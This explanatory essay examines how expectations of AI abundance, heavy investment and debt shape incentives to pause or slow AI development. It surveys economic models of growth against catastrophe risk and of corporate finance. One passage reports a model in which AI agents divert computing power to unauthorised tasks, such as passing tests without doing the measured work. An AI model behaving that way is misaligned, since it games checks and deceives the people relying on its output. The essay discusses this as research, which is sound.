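# How expectations of AI abundance change the incentives to slow or pause AI development

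## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI abundance is a large and lasting rise in output and living standards that many people expect artificial intelligence to bring. This expectation already drives a great deal of spending and borrowing. Sarah Myers West (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a US Senate committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion that year. These companies are hyperscalers, the few firms that own the largest cloud data centres. West also cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that companies would issue more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. She co-directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and is a critic of the industry.

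As this investment continues, some researchers and AI developers argue for going more slowly. A pause means that developers stop training more capable AI models for a stated time or until they meet a condition, while people keep using existing models. A slowdown, which developers also call pacing, is a deliberate cut in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, without stopping the advance. Both are forms of restraint, which means any deliberate limit on developing or using a technology, whether its makers or a government set it.

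The claim is that investing in the expectation of abundance commits people to continued scaling, that is, to improving AI by spending more on computing power, data and training. A pause or slowdown then becomes harder to choose even as the reasons for it grow. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, came close to this in January 2026, when he called AI "such a glittering prize" that restraint is very difficult, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered. But Amodei's version needs only the prize. Nobody has to have borrowed or built anything for it to be true. The fuller claim adds that past investment makes restraint harder than the prize alone would, and it runs through five steps:

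1. People come to expect AI abundance.
2. They borrow, build and invest against it.
3. Stopping then costs them more than it would have before.
4. Because it costs them more, they resist restraint.
5. Restraint ends up weaker than it would have been without the investment.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. People may expect abundance and still spend only what they can afford to lose: West notes that for years the big technology companies paid for AI infrastructure largely out of revenue, and turned to debt later. Investment may also barely change the cost of stopping. When Anthropic announced a delay to its next model in November 2026, its shares rose, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One price movement after a short delay is weak evidence about a long pause, but it is the opposite of what a simple version of step 3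 predicts.

People with a lot to lose from a slowdown don't always resist one. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after filing to sell shares to the public. But the company made this conditional on agreement from its peers abroad and on enforcement, and critics have long accused it of advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

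Step 5 is the hardest to establish. Resistance can lose, and where restraint is weak, something other than investment may be the cause. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first. Such a race could defeat restraint even if no company in it had any debt.

### A small example

Suppose a company builds an AI data center for $100 million, using $20 million from its owners and an $80 million bank loan. Customers pay $30 million a year to use the chips. Electricity and staff cost $8 million a year and loan payments are $18 million, which leaves $4 million for the owners.

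The owners' use of borrowed money to invest is called leverage, and it enlarges both gains and losses. If the hall loses a tenth of its value, the owners lose $10 million, half of what they put in.

Now a government closes the hall for a year. The owners lose $30 million of income but save $8 million of running costs, so their cost of stopping, meaning what they lose from that point on, is $22 million. This is the $4 million they would have kept plus the $18 million they still owe the bank and must find elsewhere. Before they signed the loan, giving up the project would have cost them only the $4 million a year they hoped to make. The increase from $4 million to $22 million is an example of lock-in, where earlier choices have made changing course much more expensive than it once was.

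Sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. If the building and chips cost $100 million and could be resold for $40 million, the other $60 million is sunk and should play no part in deciding whether to continue. Exposure is how much an actor's income, wealth or budget would fall if AI investment or AI share prices fell. A town that gets a tenth of its tax revenue from the building is exposed even if it invested nothing.

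If the owners had paid the whole $100 million themselves, the year's closure would still have cost them $22 million, all in lost profit. The debt in this example leaves the size of the loss unchanged but turns most of it into a bill, and owners who cannot pay the bill lose the company. Economists have formal models of when owing money, rather than losing profit, changes a decision.

### Five ways in which past investment can matter later

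The simplest is bills that will still come due. For AI developers, the main ones are compute commitments, which are contracts for future computing capacity, much of which they must pay for whether or not they use it. West lists a $300 billion deal between OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. According to the rating agency Moody's, cited in Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026), the largest technology companies also have more than half a trillion dollars of data-centre leases that do not appear on their balance sheets. Even a board that reasons perfectly has to pay such bills, though creditors can agree to wait.

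Equipment that is cheap to run once built works differently. If the hall's customers paid only $12 million a year, nobody would build another like it, because it could not cover its loan. But the existing hall would stay open, because it costs only $8 million a year to run. This is a good reason to keep using existing chips but a much weaker reason to train more capable models on them, and a pause on training leaves the chips free to serve customers.

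The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue because of what has already been spent, when only future costs and gains should count. If the customers' payments dropped to $6 million, with no prospect of recovery, the owners would lose money every day the hall was open. Keeping it open because they had already put in so much would be a mistake, which new managers or a blunt adviser might correct.

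No such correction is available when interest groups lobby against a halt. Shareholders, chip suppliers, builders and the town may be right that a halt would hurt them, even where it would help everyone else. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how constituencies form around a technology and obstruct efforts to control it once its harms become clear.

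A state that fears a crash may hold back from slowing AI development even if no one lobbies it. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* points out that American households are more exposed to shares than they were in 2000, so a fall in prices could cut their spending. US officials have already argued that the economy cannot afford a reversal, and West told the senators that a bailout of the industry was arguably under way. The fear depends on the size of the whole boom, so even a company with no debts can benefit from that fear.

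### Restraint on training, on release and on building

Whom these mechanisms protect depends on what the restraint stops. If training halts, developers keep their income from existing models and may save money for a while. Investors who bought shares expecting better models lose, as do suppliers who count on growing orders. A developer that finishes a model and then holds it back has spent the training money and earns nothing from the model, while the owner of the data centre still collects rent. A ban on new data centres hurts chipmakers, construction firms, and lenders to half-built projects, but it could enrich the owners of finished data centres, whose capacity would become scarcer.

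Reports often conflate the three. Nolan's headline about Anthropic in November 2026 describes a pause on release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay to training. Both are right, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company would delay training its next model and that it would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Because Anthropic announced both measures together, the rise in the shares cannot show what investors thought of either.

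A company's incentive to pause also depends on whether its rivals pause. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint that one actor can undertake alone from restraint that several undertake together. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals. If they all pause, it still has bills to pay but keeps its place in the market. A company might therefore refuse to pause alone but support a law that imposes the same pause on everyone.

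### Older versions of the idea

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the motor car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol.

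Collingridge then asked which technologies are worst in this respect. Genus and Stirling list his warning signs as long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Large AI data centres have all four. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning, which resembles the chain from expectation to investment quite closely. Planners feared shortage more than surplus, so they made generous forecasts of demand and built enough capacity to meet them. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand rose as forecast. Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what correcting a mistake will cost, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong.

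Collingridge states his dilemma too starkly. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He adds that following Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable takes substantial resources, and that nobody can judge how far to follow it without some ability to predict.

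Path dependence means that outcomes depend on the route taken as well as on present conditions. The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, illustrates Arthur's simplest model with two competing techniques, A and B. Some adopters start with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, others with the reverse, and each technique's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A leads by more than twenty adopters, even those who initially preferred B do better with A, so B never catches up. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make the lock-in worse.

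The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate have a strong incentive to avoid it. Puffert answers that foresight is usually poor for new products. Liebowitz and Margolis's point has some merit for AI, since a developer that thinks a pause is likely can ask for shorter contracts or a right to cancel. Arthur's mechanism is also more relevant to which kind of AI the world adopts than to how fast AI advances. The form of path dependence closest to the present claim comes from durable equipment. Puffert calls this the most trivial form, because it ends when the equipment wears out.

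Sociologists of expectations study the promise itself, a step that the economists mostly take as given. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, studied an industrial research project, the rise of membrane technology, and the international race for high-definition television. His central claim was that "promises are converted into requirements". Once others have planned around what a technology will do, its makers have to deliver it and funders have to provide what the makers need. According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), the effect is strongest before there is a market, when investment must continue without proof of value.

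West's testimony describes an AI version of this. Companies promise that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, will cure cancer and solve climate change, and they say the main obstacle is infrastructure. The promise of a cure has thus become a requirement for data centres. *Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019) observes that promoters blame disappointments on too little money or too much legislation, and they could explain a late cure the same way. *The past futures of TS promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) argues that a promise can stabilise a project as investment accumulates, but that the long wait for results can bring cycles of hype and disappointment.

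### Rival hypotheses

Expected abundance might make people more careful, because they have more to lose. Carlsmith gives the logic for two countries racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if only your country rushes, 60% if only the other rushes, and 10% if neither does. If you expect the other side to rush, you have reason to rush too. If you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the advantage of winning may well not be worth that. Both sides going slowly can then be stable, even without a treaty to enforce it. A better expected future makes survival more valuable, but it also makes each year of delay a greater loss, as Carlsmith accepts, so expected abundance can push either way. The argument also fails for anyone who does not believe in the danger.

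Profits might make companies more cautious, because a company with a large surplus can afford months of testing that a struggling one would skip. If so, restraint should be weakest among firms that are short of money, and a boom should encourage restraint as long as it brings in income faster than debt. For example, the owners of the chip hall could survive a year's closure if they had no loan.

Busts might bring regulation. A crash ruins some of the investors who would have lobbied against new rules and makes the public want them, so a boom could weaken restraint for a few years and strengthen it afterwards. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar delay in environmental policy, without any crash. Advocates of regulation often lose at first, then win as the activity grows and its harms become harder to dispute. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of polluting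 cars on the road and reduced their emissions later. The article counts this pattern as a success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible, and many advocates of an AI pause fear an irreversible loss of control over AI.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Step 5 compares the restraint we get with the restraint we would have had if nobody had invested, which no one can observe. Researchers can work around this in different ways. With economic models, they can check whether the conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and whether larger expected gains should lead a sensible planner to speed up or slow down, but they can't establish how large the effect is in practice. In experiments, they can randomly assign sunk costs or shares to people to isolate a cause, but the sums are small and the subjects are not boards or legislatures.

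Statistical studies of earlier booms use data on real votes and rules, so they bear on steps 4 and 5. But legislators who own shares in an industry may have favoured it anyway, or may represent places where it employs people, so these studies can't easily show that the shares influenced their votes. Case histories can follow the whole chain over decades, but there are few of them, and a historian who looks only at technologies that people failed to restrain will find investment in every case, whether or not it caused the failure.

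Company accounts and contracts measure steps 2 and 3 by recording who owes what, to whom, and for how long. They don't show how the debtors will behave. The evidence on that comes from the slowdowns of 2026, in which developers with large compute commitments stopped some of their work. Those stops were short and voluntary, so they are a poor guide to how the same companies would respond to a long government-imposed pause.

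## Economic models of how fast to go when abundance is expected

Economists have modeled how fast a single well-meaning planner should develop AI if it promises great wealth but might also cause a catastrophe. The planner chooses for everyone, before anyone has borrowed or built anything. The answers range from rushing ahead to never starting, mostly because the models differ in a few assumptions about what people value and how anyone learns about the danger.

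### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) presents the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He assumes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He describes the 1% figure as "completely made up". A planner chooses how many years to run the AI. If humanity survives, consumption per person then stays at the level it has reached.

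To weigh growth against the risk of death, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times consumption per person. One more year of AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of losing that value, which is an expected loss of 6% of consumption. The planner goes ahead because the gain is larger than the loss. If the risk were 2% a year, the expected loss would be 12%, and the planner would never start.

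As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The value of a year of life therefore rises faster than consumption does, and the planner stops when it reaches ten times consumption, because a 1% chance of losing it then cancels out the 10% growth. In symbols, the planner stops when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Here c is consumption, u(c) is the wellbeing, or "utility", a person gets from it, u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption, g is the growth rate, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

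With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If today's consumption is set to 1, utility and the left side of the formula both equal 6 + log c. The left side reaches 10 when log c is 4, after consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% annual growth, so with a 1% annual risk of human extinction, this planner accepts about a 33% chance of extinction over that period.

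A more curved function, 7 − 1/c, also gives a utility of 6 today, but it never exceeds 7, however rich people become. The left side of the formula is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. Economists measure this curvature with γ (gamma), which is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for this function. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years.

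If the expected growth rate in the same formula doubles to 20% and γ is 2, consumption triples before the planner stops, but the AI runs for 5.5 years, only one year longer than before. With logarithmic utility, it runs for 70 years and the chance of extinction reaches one half. Jones also thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the cases where it would raise living standards most. If growth and risk double together, g/δ stays at 10 and the planner stops at the same level of consumption as before.

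In a second version, Jones treats the risk as a single gamble taken when people adopt the AI, and calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. He compares 10% growth with a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He then assumes that AI also halves the yearly death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
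|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth lifts utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7, which would justify at most a one in seven risk if incomes otherwise stayed the same. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. The prospect of longer lives through medical cures, which AI companies already use to argue for data centres, would justify far more risk than the prospect of higher incomes, because extra years don't lose value in this model the way extra dollars do.

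Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he accepts that many people would disagree. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, which Houlden (2024) adds to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. A coding error affected the original table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, which Houlden released in August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

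### When greater productivity calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) supports caution for a different reason than Jones. Its planner values every dollar equally, so the result doesn't depend on extra consumption being worth less as people get richer, which matters so much in Jones's model. The planner is cautious because the harms grow with the technology and some users can't escape them.

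In the model economy, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If this disaster occurs, the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, since a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Some of the sectors that have switched also cannot switch back. With each year that passes without a disaster, the planner considers one less likely. A sector should switch once its yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected loss from using the new technology when a disaster occurs.

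In the paper's worked example, the planner starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming and, if it is, expects it after 20 years on average. By the paper's formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce that belief to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. Half the sectors that had switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back if the disaster happened. The best path takes about 40 years to bring the technology to every sector if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8% a year.

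One reason for this is that the potential damage is larger. The other is that delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's value. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future output at 4% a year. At 2.6% growth, waiting ten years gives up about 13% of the discounted value of everything the technology will ever produce. At 3.8% growth, the same wait gives up only 2%, because so much of the value lies in the distant future.

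The result depends on damages being large. Where a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the new technology produces there, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. Their model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate. With a 4% discount rate, it cannot be applied to the 10% growth Jones considers, or to the still faster growth some enthusiasts expect.

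In the model, the technology also improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it. The model therefore supports limiting release and use while capabilities continue to advance, rather than stopping training. Companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Faster growth makes them more cautious too, but only if each company stands to lose more in a disaster than it earns from the technology. A company that can go bankrupt may not meet that condition.

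### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about AI's harms as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that much of their case for delay comes from this assumption, because waiting teaches people nothing if they can discover harms only by using AI.

Invented numbers can illustrate his two-period model. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4. Using it for one period therefore loses 0.2 on average. But using it everywhere reveals whether it is harmful, and the planner withdraws it if it is. There is a 70% chance that it is harmless and society gains 1 in the second period. If the planner values next period's gains at 90% of present ones, that prospect is worth 0.63 today. This outweighs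 the expected loss in the first period, so the planner should adopt AI at once.

If nobody can withdraw the AI, the same bet loses 0.38, because a harmful technology keeps doing more damage than good. Gans finds that in this case learning makes an optimistic planner slow down, while a mildly pessimistic one may still allow a little use to learn from it.

Both papers use schools as an example. Gans points out that a laboratory test can't reveal how pupils and teachers will adapt to AI over several years. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once AI is common in schools, removing it may be impossible even if it clearly harms learning. If both are right, the only way to discover the harm is to risk being unable to reverse it. Gans's argument for early use is strongest for harms that people can notice and undo. It can't apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to withdraw the technology.

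*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and nobody can reverse a step once it is taken. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants.

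Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale she would choose herself on the evidence so far, and she raises the cap as evidence of safety comes in. The cap stops the company from scaling faster than she would. If the company chooses to go slower, it has seen a reason to wait despite its bias towards scaling, so society does at least as well as it would at the cap. Many taxes and other schemes could lead to a worse outcome if the regulator misjudged the company's information or motives.

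They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon later. But the proof covers only companies that lose something when society loses, so it doesn't apply to a company that profits from a harmful technology.

### The danger of staying where we are

The models discussed so far assume that the planner is safe while waiting. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops this assumption. If dangerous technologies already exist, slower progress may expose the world to them for longer.

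Suppose a stage of technology carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the world needs 30 years to get through it. The chance of a catastrophe during the stage is 26%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 15 years and the chance falls to 14%. If progress continues at the original speed but stops for ten years in the middle, the chance rises to 33%. If it stops forever, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Faster progress lowers the total risk even if it makes the next few years more dangerous, as long as the world becomes safe enough later.

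Trammell and Aschenbrenner think technological development could become safe because richer societies give up more consumption for safety. This applies Jones's point about the rising value of life to a society that can spend money to reduce the risk. The danger first rises with technology and then falls as governments pay to control it. The effect can begin before the wealth arrives, because a planner who expects faster growth has more to lose and so should adopt stricter safety policy now. Expected abundance is therefore a reason both to speed up technological progress and to spend more on safety.

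Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result assumes that the danger depends on which technologies exist, not on how quickly people develop them. If each major development carries a separate, fixed risk, going faster only brings those risks forward, while stopping avoids the later ones. If haste makes each development riskier, going faster can raise the total risk. In a revised version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

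Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument also requires safety to speed up along with everything else. The 2024 paper includes an example in which protective tools and policies improve independently of the rest of technology. Their formula gives a 14% chance of long-term survival if the dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, and no chance if it grows with time to the power of 1.5. People who want to pause AI training generally have something like this example in mind, since they expect safety research to continue during the pause. If that research needs more capable models to study, a pause would slow it too, and the main argument would apply again.

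### The cost of delay to people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence would cure disease and ageing. He compares launching it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it didn't kill everyone, would keep people's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise average remaining life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's 97% is far above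 Jones's 29% mainly because Bostrom assumes a much longer life and, in this first calculation, values the thousandth year as much as the next one.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's answers are less extreme when the planner can delay the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than the risk of dying that year, which is about 2.5%. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is eight months. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens these delays to 11.3 years and 2.6 years.

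Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore often favours reaching that point quickly and then delaying its release for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach gives little support to a pause in training today, and in many of the cases he models, the best choice is to speed up development before the final delay.

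The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom expects older people to gain more from speed than younger ones, so Häggström's objection partly reflects a higher estimate of the risk. According to Bostrom's figures, someone who puts the initial risk at 95% should wait 15.5 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

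Some objections to the 97% calculation do not depend on the estimate of risk. The calculation treats a chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people. It therefore implies that killing 96% of humanity would be justified if the rest got 1,400 years each, which very few people would accept. It also gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom notes his own 2003 argument that very long delays could be best for a planner who counts everyone who might ever live.

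Existing people also care about more than their own lifespans. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom agrees that many people want their children to do well and the world not to end. He replies that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that his calculation is meant as one part of a fuller moral view. That defence is reasonable, but it means the 97% can't serve as a policy recommendation.

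### What one planner leaves out

The models by Jones, by Bostrom, and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner each have a single decision-maker who sets the pace for the whole world. Those by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Koh and Sanguanmoo add companies with their own interests, but regulators can still impose a tax or a cap without anyone lobbying against it. None of the models includes a rival country that overtakes the one that waits, or a government that loses an election because it slowed growth. In Jones's model the poor should accept more risk than the rich, and in Bostrom's the old and sick should accept more than the young and healthy. A planner can average these interests, but real governments have to deal with whoever has the most influence.

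The models also leave out debt. When Jones's planner stops the AI, people keep their higher consumption and nobody has data-centre loans to repay. In reality, people who expect to be richer have good reason to borrow now, and they would still owe the money after a stop. Bostrom comes closest to addressing this when he lists ways a pause could go wrong. He mentions that it might cause a recession and make people fight over limited resources, but he leaves this out of his calculations.

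In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator keeps to her speed limit partly because her interests never change. A finance ministry's interests would change if it came to depend on taxes from AI companies after setting the limit. Acemoglu and Lensman do include irreversible choices, but their planner foresees the problem and so moves more slowly at the start.

Expected abundance alone can therefore be a reason to speed up AI development or to slow it down, even before anyone has invested in it. A government that refuses to slow AI during a boom may be protecting investors. Or it may value growth and longer lives as Jones's less cautious planner does, in which case it would have refused without the boom.

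## Economic models of how debt and irreversible investment bind later choices

Unlike the planners in the previous section, companies and governments usually owe money, and economists have studied how this changes their choices. They start from the textbook rule that sunk costs should not affect a decision. Past investment still matters to a company that follows this rule, because it leaves the company with debts and with equipment that is cheap to run, and both change what each option will cost from now on.

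Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, note that firms have a reason to invest in plant that lowers the cost of each further unit, because it commits them to compete more aggressively. This effect is limited for AI chips. If a customer would pay $3 an hour for a chip, a developer that trains on it gives up $3 an hour, whether it owns the chip or rents it. Owning chips makes training cheap only when there is more capacity than customers want. Pausing then saves almost nothing, because nobody will pay for the chips it frees.

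### When fixed bills turn a pause into a default

Suppose an AI developer starts the year with $20 billion in cash. It takes in $50 billion from customers and pays $60 billion for compute, which leaves $10 billion. Next year it will take in $100 billion if it trains a new model, or $55 billion if it pauses. Its cash at the end of that year depends on how much compute it has already agreed to buy.

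| Compute bills next year | Cash left with a new model | Cash left after a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 5 |
| 80 | 30 | 15 short, so it defaults |

A full year's pause costs 45 in lost revenue either way, but the developer can survive it only if its bills are 65 or less. With bills of 80, it could pause for at most eight months, assuming each month costs an equal share of the 45.

Expecting abundance makes the larger commitment look safe. If the new model brings in 100, the company can comfortably pay bills of 80, and a board that never expects to pause has no reason to budget for one.

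The company can survive being 15 short if its future profits are worth more than that, because somebody should be willing to lend it the money, or its suppliers should agree to wait. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) finds that such renegotiation can undo the binding effect of debt when both sides know the same things, but generally not when one side knows more. A developer knows its own sales better than its suppliers do, so if it asks for more time because of a safety pause, they may suspect it is losing customers.

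### Why owners can ignore a disaster

Suppose the new model also carries a 10% chance of a disaster that costs outsiders 500. The expected harm of 50 exceeds the extra revenue of 45, so anyone who counted both would pause.

The owners don't have to count both. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have put into a company. With bills of 60, training leaves them 50 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 45, while pausing leaves them 5. They do better by training as long as the chance of disaster is below 90%. If they had to pay the full 500 themselves, they would do better by training only if that chance were below 9%.

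Most of this gap would exist even at a company with few debts, because the disaster is ten times larger than everything the owners could lose. Debt matters more for medium-sized harms. If the disaster cost 40, owners with bills of 60 would have 50 left after paying them and would bear the whole loss. With bills of 80, they would have only 30 left to lose, and somebody else would bear the other 10.

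Debt also makes owners more willing to take risks when creditors bear part of the losses. Brander and Lewis trace this idea to Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). In a version of the example without the disaster, the new model has an even chance of bringing in 100 or nothing. Its average revenue is 50, less than the 55 from pausing, so a developer with no bills would pause. Once its bills exceed 20, its owners do better on average by training, because they keep the gains and the suppliers take much of the loss. With bills of 80, the owners get nothing from pausing and an average of 15 from training. Training reduces the suppliers' average payment from 65 to 45.

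Brander and Lewis apply this to two rival firms that choose how much to borrow, then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. Owners of an indebted firm ignore the outcomes in which it goes bankrupt, so they produce more if extra output is most profitable when demand is strong. The rival responds by producing less, which gives each firm a reason to borrow. When both borrow, they overproduce and both earn less. If extra output is most profitable when demand is weak, debt leads firms to produce less instead. A new AI model is probably most profitable when demand for AI is strong, as in the first case.

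An AI developer that cannot pay for a disaster it causes leaves others to bear the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers which developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Based on 2025 figures, which are now out of date, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if their investors stayed calm. Even the four largest companies named here could not cover a disaster costing trillions.

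Trout also cites studies that found firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. The owners may be gambling, or the firms may be unable to afford precautions.

Even without limited liability, a developer may discount a disaster because it expects its rivals to cause the same one if it holds back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the size of a catastrophe that would hit everyone has no effect on whether a racer waits. Making each racer liable for the damage does deter them if the liability is large enough, but only if they can pay.

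Investors may also build too much capacity. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing power to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the work it was meant to measure. More diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Each investor treats that risk as fixed because one firm's capacity barely changes it. Under the model's conditions, investors together build too much, and a small coordinated cut in capacity would leave people better off.

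With two industries, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, more AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. The software industry's AI agents then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion falls.

### Lenders as a brake

A lender gains nothing extra when a borrower's gamble pays off, but loses money when it fails. Brander and Lewis find that a firm run by its lenders would, in the standard case, produce less than one run by its owners. Lenders rarely run companies, but they can influence them through contracts. In *Stockholder, Manager, and Creditor Interests*, Jensen and Smith analyse how terms in bonds, leases and insurance policies let creditors monitor and limit what a company does.

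Lenders can also charge for the risk. In *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts*, lenders know less than the borrower and design the loan to account for this. The resulting cost of finance makes indebted firms compete less aggressively. Povel and Raith (2004) list models in which debt makes firms more aggressive, models in which it makes them less aggressive, and models in which it can do either, so theory alone does not settle the direction of the effect.

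In the example, whether the developer's suppliers should want a pause depends on how much it owes them. Suppose again that training has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs 500, and that if the developer goes bankrupt, its suppliers and the disaster's victims share its money in proportion to their claims. With bills of 60, a pause pays the suppliers in full, while training pays them about 55 on average, so they should prefer the pause. With bills of 80, the developer can't afford to pause. A pause would pay the suppliers only 65, while training would pay them about 74 on average, so they should prefer training.

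### Investment as a move against the regulator

Firms can change what a regulator will do by refusing to invest. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, note that many environmental rules work only if firms first buy equipment that makes compliance affordable. If no firm buys it, enforcing the rule becomes so expensive that the regulator may drop it. Firms that foresee this have a reason not to buy the equipment.

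*Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) gives the US Clean Air Act of 1970 as an example. Industry claimed that the proposed emission standards would shut down factories, and in 1977 Congress weakened and postponed them. A government could face the same problem if it allowed further training only in highly secure data centres and no developer built one.

Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax may not solve this problem but tradeable permits can. Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose taxing firms that don't invest and giving the money to those that do, so that each firm invests to avoid subsidising its rival. This can work when two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, but at most one invests when they compete on price. Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, adds that firms expecting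 direct rules have a reason to imitate each other, so the same industry could end up with either high or low investment.

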